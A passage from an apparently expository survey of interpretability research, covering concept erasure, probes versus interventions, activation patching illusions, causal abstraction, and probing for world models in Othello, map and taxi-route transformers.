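A gender probe that uses only the second number is always right, and the nearest biographies are 4 units from its boundary. A probe with the weights (0.6, 0.8) is also always right, and its nearest biographies are 5 units away, since 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Training favours the wider gap, so it produces the second probe, which uses profession as well as gender. Deleting that probe's direction turns a male surgeon's activation into (3, 4) − 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0, 0). The model now has to guess on 80% of the biographies, and its expected accuracy drops from 100% to 60%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had used gender.

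Deleting a random direction would not reveal the mistake. In an activation with thousands of numbers, a random direction is almost at right angles to the one that matters, so deleting it barely changes the output.

Kumar and colleagues tested concept deletion on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, by holding it constant in the training data. Deleting the concept should therefore have had no effect. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the data used for the deletion contained any correlation between negation and contradiction, repeated deletion eventually reduced this classifier to guessing. Two tweet classifiers fell below 60% accuracy when the researchers deleted the gender or race of the tweet's author.

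Stopping the deletion early did not solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier whose accuracy had only just begun to drop depended more on the unwanted concept than before. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend first testing any deletion method on a classifier known not to use the concept. That is practical for small classifiers, but nobody has a large language model known not to use, say, part of speech.

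Later methods delete much less. *LEACE* (2023) describes the smallest linear edit that gives every group the same average activation:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, $P$ picks out the part correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two values, the edit removes a single direction.

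If the groups have equal average activations, a linear probe trained with any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression, cannot achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. Replacing every activation with its group's average never increases the probe's average loss. When the averages are equal, the probe then receives the same input every time and can only make a constant guess.

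Kumar and colleagues' objection still applies despite this guarantee. In the example, the first number is higher for men on average because more of them are surgeons. LEACE must remove that difference, so it subtracts 1.8 from the number for men and adds 1.8 for women. If the number is a logit margin, the model's confidence that a male surgeon is a surgeon falls from 95% to 77%, although the model never used gender. A variant called SPLINCE also preserves the activations' covariance with the task label, here the profession, which should limit this kind of damage.

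The guarantee also doesn't mean that the information is gone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can rank two groups better than chance even when their average scores are equal. After LEACE, the scores in the last column still rank men above women with an AUROC of 0.64. Someone who labelled every score above zero "man" would be right 80% of the time. A model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they may recover information that no linear probe can find. LEACE's developers suspect that it is infeasible in general to erase a concept so that no nonlinear method can recover it, without destroying much else.

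Even so, the size of the edit can change which layer appears to matter most. *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT. The older method removed 360 dimensions and did the most damage at layer 6, while the paper's own method removed 17 and did the most damage at layer 11. A researcher using the older method would have looked for the model's use of part of speech in the wrong layer.

They also used LEACE to remove part-of-speech information at every layer of several language models, and measured the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. For LLaMA 30B, the loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96, while random deletion left it at 0.62. An earlier method that also gives groups equal averages raised it to 3.16, so that method alone would have overstated the importance of part of speech. The LEACE figure may still be too high, because a word's part of speech is correlated with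 much else that helps predict the next word.

### Syntax probes and grammatical performance

Another approach is to test whether models with better probe scores also perform better. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) did this for grammar in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, using 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained three kinds of linear probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which, then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence ending in "donates".

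None of the three probes predicted the models' overall accuracy. The best explained about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Two of the probes predicted accuracy in one of 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words such as "themselves" with the noun they refer to. That may be a coincidence, since a control probe trained only on similarities in word meaning also predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

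To choose between "donate" and "donates", a model must connect the verb to "guests", not "waiter". Agarwal and colleagues checked, sentence by sentence, whether the probe found this connection when the model chose correctly. In three of four difficult kinds of sentence, the two results disagreed 40% to 60% of the time for most models, about as often as two coin tosses would.

These results show that syntax probes predict grammatical performance poorly, but they don't show that models ignore the syntax the probes find. There were only 32 models, and their overall accuracies were close together, so any relationship between probe scores and accuracy would be hard to detect. And if all the models used the same syntactic information equally well, probe scores would not predict the remaining differences in accuracy. Testing whether a model uses the information still requires changing its activations.

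### Directions that decode well and steer badly

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, used the same directions to test decoding and to test whether changing the activation affects the output. They studied facts such as "Paris is part of France" and "a dolphin is a cetacean", and estimated one direction for each parent category. To test decoding, they checked whether the activation for "Paris" lay furthest along the "France" direction. To test the effect on the output, they subtracted the "France" direction, added the "Germany" direction, and counted a success if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France". The table gives both success rates in percent for two of their four models.

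| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B: decoded | Llama 3.2 3B: changed | Qwen3 14B: decoded | Qwen3 14B: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76 | 63 | 76 | 55 |
| Research topics | 69 | 14 | 58 | 12 |
| People | 92 | 69 | 85 | 25 |
| Organisations | 96 | 75 | 90 | 46 |
| Organisms | 90 | 65 | 80 | 12 |

For organisms, the directions decoded the right category 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B but changed its answer only 12% of the time. The model must still have used its information about organisms in some form, because Sakata and colleagues included only facts that each model had answered correctly. The directions apparently captured either a version of that information that had little influence on the answer, or only part of the version that influenced it.

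The contrast also appeared when directions estimated in one domain were tested in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding often still worked fairly well, but success at changing the answer dropped sharply. A probe that works across many subjects may therefore rely on general cues that play little part in the model's answers on any of them.

Deleting decodable information sometimes damages a model too broadly to show what the model uses that information for. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both text and images. Two of them, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for understanding and generating images. Deleting one direction associated with generation mainly harmed performance on text problems that involve imagining a space. Probes could also decode spatial information from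 the understanding pathway, but deleting directions there harmed performance on spatial and logical problems alike. The researchers conclude that this information is entangled with the models' general abilities, so the test cannot show whether the models use it for spatial problems in particular.

Random directions often account for very little of an activation, so Zhang and colleagues also used a stricter control. In Chameleon-7B, they compared their direction with others that removed the same amount. Removing their direction harmed performance on spatial problems 15.2 points more than on logical ones, while the comparison directions showed no such difference (−1.9 points on average).

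### Decoding and steering during training

Information can also become decodable at a different point in training from when it starts to influence the output. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) reports experiments on copies of Pythia, a family of open models, saved at different points in training. The prompt listed several items, each paired with a task, then added distracting text and asked for the task of one item. In one experiment on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, probe accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2% over training, while the model's own accuracy reached only 61.0%. The prompt contained six pairs, so guessing among them would give 16.7%.

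The researchers then tried to repair the model's wrong answers by pushing its activations towards a different task. The table shows how many answers they repaired when they pushed towards the correct task, towards the task the probe picked, or in a random direction.

| Training step | Wrong answers | Repaired, correct task | Repaired, probe's task | Repaired, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
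| 1,000 | 324 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 8,000 | 298 | 239 | 56 | 12 |
| 143,000 | 271 | 241 | 174 | 21 |

At step 1,000, pushing the model towards a task repaired almost none of its errors. By step 8,000, pushing towards the correct task repaired 80% of the errors, but pushing towards the probe's choice repaired only 19%. The two pushes are identical whenever the probe is right, so the probe must have been wrong on at least 61% of these errors. The model therefore already responded to the correct push at a stage when the probe usually could not identify the correct task. By the end of training, pushing towards the probe's choice repaired 64%.

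The edited layer varied between steps, so the comparison over time is not exact. Successfully pushing the model along a direction also does not show that the model normally relies on that direction. In a larger Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the two kinds of repair improved more nearly together.

Ravulapalli and Chadha also tested whether the model lost information on the way to its output. They trained one decoder on the final activations and another on the scores the model gave to the possible answers. When the fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model answered wrongly, the two decoders were right 14% and 18% of the time, with no advantage for the activations. Both decoders had few training examples and were tested on differently worded prompts, so the comparison could have missed a small loss of information.

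## Interventions that give false confirmation

To check whether a model uses information that a probe has found, researchers usually edit the model's activations. But an edit can produce the predicted change through a mechanism the model does not normally use. Researchers may then conclude that the model uses information it normally ignores.

### Copying activations between runs

A common kind of edit is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two landmarks:

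1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the activation of one component, such as the MLP in one layer.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the recorded one.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual and see whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component seems to matter for recalling where a landmark is.

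Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a version called causal tracing to find where a model recalls facts. It takes three runs on one prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal. In the second, the researchers add random noise to the word vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer. The third run has the same noise, but the researchers restore one activation to its value from the first run. The effect of that activation is

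$$P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one activation restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

Meng and colleagues tried this on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

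### Editing a fact where tracing finds it

If the middle MLPs store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues developed ROME, which alters one weight matrix in one MLP so that the subject's activation produces a new output. They used it to insert false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the false answer became more probable than the true one in essentially every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. Edits worked best on reworded prompts when they targeted the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, where tracing had also found large effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that those MLPs store the facts.

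That comparison averaged over many facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. The correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

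Part of the reason is that ROME almost always succeeded. On a scale where 100% means that the edit made the false answer certain, it averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last. That left little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests the layer explained less of the variation in edit success, 58.5% on average, yet tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

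The high scores partly fit Meng and colleagues' conjecture, which predicts that edits will work in many middle layers. The conjecture does not explain why edits also worked at layers 1 and 25, although the score covers only the original wording of the prompt. Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." On this view, an edit in one layer can override a fact stored in another. They still think tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a run. But they argue that where to edit is a different question, so a successful edit is not necessarily further evidence about where the model stored the fact.

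### An edit that opens a new route

Patching a whole component shows at best that the component matters. To find where a model represents one property, researchers often patch a single direction $v$ of length one and leave the rest of the activation alone. If $h$ is the original activation and $h'$ the one from the other run, the patched activation is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$$

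Makelov and colleagues show how this can go wrong in a network that copies its input. Given a number $x$, the network computes the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and then outputs 0 times the first number, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first number has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is dormant, meaning it stays at zero for every input. The output therefore comes entirely from the third number.

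Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and patch in activations from a run on the input 5. The activation is (1, 0, 1) for input 1 and (5, 0, 5) for input 5.

| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second combined | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, $v = (1/\sqrt{2},\, 1/\sqrt{2},\, 0)$. The two activations differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the patch adds 2 to each of the first two numbers. The output does not depend on the first number, but the change to the second raises the output by 4, to 5, exactly as patching the third number does. The patch works because the first number differs between the inputs and the second can influence the output, although neither does both. A researcher who judged directions only by their effect on the output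 could not tell that the network does not normally use this one.

A language model's MLPs have plenty of room for such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small computes an internal activation of 3,072 numbers, uses a matrix to reduce it to 768, and adds the result to the residual stream. At least three quarters of the dimensions inside the MLP therefore have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 completes this sentence with "Mary", which requires it to track which name is repeated. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching it has the desired effect. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, to make the model answer "John". They searched the MLP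 in layer 8, which earlier work had found to be unimportant for this task, and the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit margin in favor of the correct name, and how often the wrong name scored higher. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

| What they patched | Margin reduced by | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
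| MLP: direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: same direction without the part that later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: same direction without the part that three key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Most of the effect in the MLP depended on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks. The search found a direction with a stronger effect after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction did not require anything the MLP had learned.

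They concede that the MLP might instead contain two real signals about the names that normally cancel out, and that the patch changes only one of them. They find this less likely, partly because their argument predicts such directions in every MLP between two components that pass a signal through the residual stream. It would be surprising if all of those MLPs contained real signals that happened to cancel.

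### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which several of them had helped develop. They reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how networks spread information over many numbers.

They first argue that Makelov and colleagues' own test would reject a direction they consider genuine. In the copying network, that direction is the third number, (0, 0, 1). Part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), also has no effect on the output, because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching along the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output only from 1 to 1.8.

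However, this figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a direction of length one, and rescaling the remaining part to that length gives a patched activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. The combined direction also passes the corrected test, because its remaining part points the same way. So the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this small network, but it does not reject the genuine one. Makelov and colleagues say that calling one direction genuine is artificial here, since rotating the network's axes swaps the two.

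The second objection concerns GPT-2, where Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP patch changed only 4.2% of answers. They read this as a failure to find anything. They also show how the margin can mislead. A patch that lowers the probability of the correct name from 50.5% to 50.25% removes about half of the margin without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that models often spread a signal over several components, so one that accounts for half the margin matters even if it cannot change the answer alone. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that the MLP result is mainly a warning to researchers who rely on the margin, because it would not have misled anyone who counted changed answers.

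In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that, when patched, made the model give the location of one landmark for another. The effect again disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that the model ignores. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was fitted to and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it would probably not work on others. That is a good reason to distrust such a direction, and it supports the warning that a successful patch does not show where a model stores a fact.

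The same mechanism may explain why editing works in so many layers. Makelov and colleagues show that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resemble edits along a single direction. When the researchers removed the part of that direction that does not affect later layers, the edits had almost no effect. ROME may therefore insert a fact by activating a dormant route through an MLP that never stored the fact.

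### Matching a network to any algorithm

Researchers also use patching to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. For the sentences about names, one candidate algorithm first determines whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then answers with the other name. The researcher looks for a part of the activation that corresponds to the first step, swaps it between two runs, and checks whether the network gives the same answer as the algorithm would after the same swap. Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps for which the answers match.

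To find the part of the activation that represents the intermediate step, the researcher trains a reversible map that turns the activation into a new list of numbers. The researcher swaps the numbers that stand for the step, reverses the map and lets the network continue. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map, in effect a rotation, but the definition of a match does not require the map to be linear.

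Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the map, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes that the network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in order, that every layer keeps different inputs distinct, and that at every layer, each possible answer can be produced by some activation. Roughly, an unrestricted map can then identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and supply an activation that makes the network give that answer. Pimentel, a co-author, had used the same assumption about distinct inputs to argue that activations contain as much information about grammar as the text does.

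The theorem does not cover networks that cannot do the task, but Sutter and colleagues tested such networks in experiments. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a task based on sentences about names. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of every size with 100% interchange accuracy. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, yet with an eight-layer map the algorithm matched it almost perfectly throughout training. The map is a neural network trained on the right answers, so it can learn the task itself, much as a powerful probe can.

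A powerful map can also hide where a computation takes place. In another task, a small network judged whether two pairs of items were of the same kind, both equal or both unequal. Linear maps matched one algorithm well in early layers but much less well in the third, while nonlinear maps matched it almost perfectly in all three. But interchange accuracy stayed around 50%, even with a nonlinear map, for an algorithm that kept a copy of the first item. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map's limited size. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it.

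### Several explanations that pass

Even strict limits on the map may leave more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One task was XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These algorithms differ in their intermediate values. When both inputs are 1, both intermediate values are 1 in the first algorithm and 0 in the second.

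Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms against a network with two hidden layers of three units each. Both algorithms had perfect interchange accuracy, and each matched the network in several different places. The researchers then reversed the order and looked first for circuits, parts of the network that could do the task without the rest. Many circuits gave the right answer for every input, and the computations of the units in a single circuit could be interpreted in several consistent ways.

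These networks are tiny, and richer tasks might rule out more explanations. But larger networks also contain many more candidate circuits and often have redundant routes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this redundancy lets incompatible causal explanations fit the same behaviour, and that more targeted interventions are needed to narrow them down. Méloux and colleagues also consider requiring only that an explanation predict or control the network, not that it be unique. An explanation that meets this standard may be enough to change a model's behaviour, but not to support a claim that the model reasons in one particular way.

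### What controls can catch

Elazar and colleagues used random directions as a control for deletion. Random directions are a weak comparison for a direction found by a search, because the search has already picked the most effective of a vast number of candidates. A fairer control repeats the entire search on a network with random weights. This would have given reason to doubt both the MLP direction in GPT-2 and the nonlinear maps in Pythia.

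Researchers can also vary the size of the edit. An effect that appears only with unusually large edits shows that the model can respond to a direction, but not that it normally does. A response that changes smoothly with the size of the edit doesn't establish this either. In the copying network, patching the combined direction from runs on 2, 3 or 4 gives exactly those outputs, just as patching the third number does. The problem is visible only in the whole patched activation, where the second number is nonzero, although it is zero for every real input. Researchers therefore have to compare the full activation, not just its value along the edited direction, with the activations that ordinary inputs produce.

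Tests on held-out inputs detect maps that have memorised their training examples. Sutter and colleagues' nonlinear maps failed when tested on names that were not used in training. Makelov and colleagues also tested the MLP direction in GPT-2 on new names, objects and sentence patterns, but those tests did not reveal that the direction was misleading.

Limiting the map to linear functions makes it harder for the map to learn the task itself. In the largest Pythia model, interchange accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues see this as intuitive support for linear maps but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction when there is reason to think the model represents the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers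 have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, as they do with probes.

The misleading directions that Makelov and colleagues found are linear, so using a linear map does not prevent the problem. They recommend searching in the residual stream, since everything that earlier layers add at a token must pass through it. They also traced which components write to the direction and which read from it. In GPT-2, the attention heads that earlier work had identified as the source of the signal wrote to the residual-stream direction. That direction was also close to the one that the later name-choosing heads are most sensitive to, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

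## World models that probes find and behaviour contradicts

Probes can also recover many related facts at once, such as the contents of every square on a game board or the locations of thousands of cities. Researchers often call this a world model, an internal copy of whatever produced the training data, and treat it as evidence that the model understands the subject. A model that understood its subject should also cope with situations its training did not cover, but several models with an apparently accurate map or board in their activations do not.

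### A board inside a game-playing model

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 20 million random games of Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip the discs they enclose. The model was given only lists of squares, without a board or the rules, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal just 0.01% of the time. The researchers then trained a new model without any of the games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible. It made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time on a test set that included that opening, which shows that the low error rate did not come from memorising games.

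They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, nonlinear probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% for a copy of the model with random weights. Linear probes misclassified at least 20%, which seemed to show that the model had no simple linear representation of the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that it does have one, if discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move instead of by colour. Converting those labels to colours is the coin-toss problem again, which a linear probe cannot solve.

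Li and colleagues also adjusted the model's activations until the probe reported a different state for one square, then checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. The edits cut the average number of wrong or missing moves from 2.68 to 0.12 on ordinary positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on positions that legal play can never reach. The researchers chose the edits for their effect on the probe, not by searching for changes that produced the right moves. This is good evidence that the model uses the board to choose legal moves.

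### Maps made from place names

Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, looked for a map in early language models, using 3,527 cities. They trained probes to predict each city's coordinates, then trained them again with the coordinates shuffled among the cities, as a control task. Their score is the share of the control error that disappears on the real task:

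$$\text{error reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{error with real coordinates}}{\text{error with shuffled coordinates}}$$

Linear probes scored between 0.36 for GPT-2 and 0.56 for a large BERT. They scored 0.50 for Word2Vec, an older model that uses fixed word vectors. The probes were typically off by 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, and Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models encoded only limited geographic information.

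Larger models did much better. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested Llama-2 70B on 39,585 places around the world. Linear probes accounted for 91% of the variation in coordinates (an R² of 0.91), but only 36% for places within New York City. They also accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died. Gurnee and Tegmark called the model's representations of space and time "basic ingredients of a world model".

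Gurnee and Tegmark also considered the objection that the model might represent only which country a place is in, while the probe learns from its labels where the countries are. To test this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The error on those countries rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes usually put the missing countries in the right direction but not in the right place, which Gurnee and Tegmark considered weak evidence for a map. In a limited test of whether the model uses such representations, they fixed one date-related neuron in Llama-2 7B at different values, and this changed the decade the model gave for a song, a film and a book.

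In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) repeated the analysis with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear together. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of about 0.5, compared with 0.88 for Llama-2 7B. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79. Much of the map can therefore be recovered from word associations alone, because places in the same country share a language, institutions and neighbours.

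Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama's estimates with its average estimate for the place's true country. The R² for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the differences among Llama's estimates within a country made its latitude estimates less accurate overall. But Llama still had a median error of 758 kilometres, against 2,448 for the article vectors. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack maps, and the comparison does not cover interventions such as the one on the date neuron.

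### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A city's street map allows a stricter test because it determines exactly which routes are possible. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes among Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route listed a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model was trained on shortest routes, one on shortest routes under varying traffic, and one on random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and linear probes recovered the current intersection at least 91% of the time.

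Predicting legal next moves is weak evidence that an AI has learned a world model. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, would make a legal move in over 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Most positions allow the same next moves, so telling two apart may require looking many moves ahead.

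The test therefore uses longer sequences and has two parts. The first, compression, compares two histories that lead to the same state. For example, "north, east" and "east, north" may reach the same corner. If the destination is also the same, the model should accept the same continuations after both. The model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. A pair of histories scores 0 if the model accepts some continuation after one but not the other, and 1 otherwise.

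The second part, distinction, compares two different states. Suppose that "east, east, south" is legal from corner A, but that from corner B the last street is missing. Both corners allow "east", so a test of the next turn cannot separate them. Let $D$ be the set of shortest continuations that are legal from A but not from B, and $M$ the set that the model accepts after a route to A but not after a route to B. Then

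$$\text{recall} = \frac{|D \cap M|}{|D|}$$

Precision, conversely, takes the shortest continuations that the model accepts from A but not from B and measures what share of them are actually legal only from A.

Vafa and colleagues also forced detours, by randomly replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones. The table gives percentages.

| Training routes | Position decoded | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
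|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91 | 10 | 35 | 20 | 99 | 8 | 0 |
| Shortest, varying traffic | 92 | 5 | 37 | 24 | 96 | 3 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 50 | 99 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 74 |

The first two models' low recall is partly expected. Their training data contained no wandering taxis, so a good predictor of that data would give many legal continuations a low probability. Their collapse in performance after a few detours is harder to explain this way, because a driver with a map could find another route.

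The random-walk model did much better, but Vafa and colleagues argue that it too lacked a coherent map. When they drew the streets implied by its routes, some ran in impossible directions and others passed over existing streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional slips.

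The same test gave better results for Othello, where the model trained on random games did well on both parts, though one trained on championship games did badly. Language models also did badly on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 21% on compression. When two sets of clues left the same seating plans possible, it often judged new clues differently depending on which set it had seen.

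### A good map and a poor sense of position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the random-walk model. They computed an average activation for each intersection and identified the taxi's position by finding the closest average. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

They then tested whether the model used these positions. They took pairs of intersections that were both one move from the destination but required different moves, and edited the activation to replace one intersection with the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the correct move for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection. The edits used 1.5 times the natural strength, but edits at natural strength still worked 76.5% of the time. The model also had a separate "compass" for the direction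 of the destination. Without it, the model still made legal moves but found distant destinations much harder to reach.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal moves to overlap between the activations for different intersections. The model represents thousands of intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so a strong signal for one partly activates others. Late in a long ride, if the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens and the noise grows. The model may then choose a move that is legal at some other intersection. Such moments made up 0.1% of positions in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the kind of test used to draw the impossible streets. This uneven distribution also weakens Vafa and colleagues' control, which spread its errors at random.

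When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of the correct position after every move, the share of rides without illegal moves rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and compression from 52.4% to 69.1%. So the model had a usable map but often lost track of its position. Enough failures remain that this may not be the whole explanation.

This defence does not apply to the models trained on shortest routes. In those two models, only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections met the 90% standard, and position edits worked reliably at similarly few. Yet the original probes had decoded these models' positions with over 90% accuracy. The two studies used different readouts. An average over rides also gives more weight to busy intersections, so it can be high even if the model barely represents many places.

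Training methods also affect the results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 71% for a model that also learned to predict its own next activation. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a model to predict several turns at once improved compression but slightly lowered the model's precision in telling states apart.

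### Learning a new task from a few examples

A model might use its internal representation of a game board only to choose legal moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by measuring inductive bias, a learner's tendency to favour some conclusions when the data allow several.

For Othello, they gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a copy of the model on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its guesses for other positions. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Different orders of moves can produce the same board, so a model that relies on the board should make the same guess for both. This gives two measures, averaged over the sets of labels:

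$$R = P(\text{same guess} \mid \text{same board}), \qquad D = P(\text{different guesses} \mid \text{different boards})$$

The Othello transformer's scores, rescaled so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, were 0.70 on $R$ and 0.62 on $D$. On different boards that allowed the same legal moves, $D$ fell to 0.46. The model therefore seems to have grouped boards partly by their legal moves, which is all that its original task required.

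But an untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so these scores alone would suggest that learning Othello had made the model worse. On the task of judging which colour had more discs on the board, the trained model was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained one 75.4%. Training had clearly improved the model in a way that the two scores didn't measure. Across models, better scores did correlate with better performance on such tasks, with coefficients between 0.46 and 0.97.

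The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. An orbit gives almost no information about the planet's mass, so the researchers supplied two true forces for each test system. After that, only the distance varied. A program that searched for a formula to fit the model's predictions returned a different one for each of five samples. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time, although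 its task was easier because the transformer had to infer those quantities.

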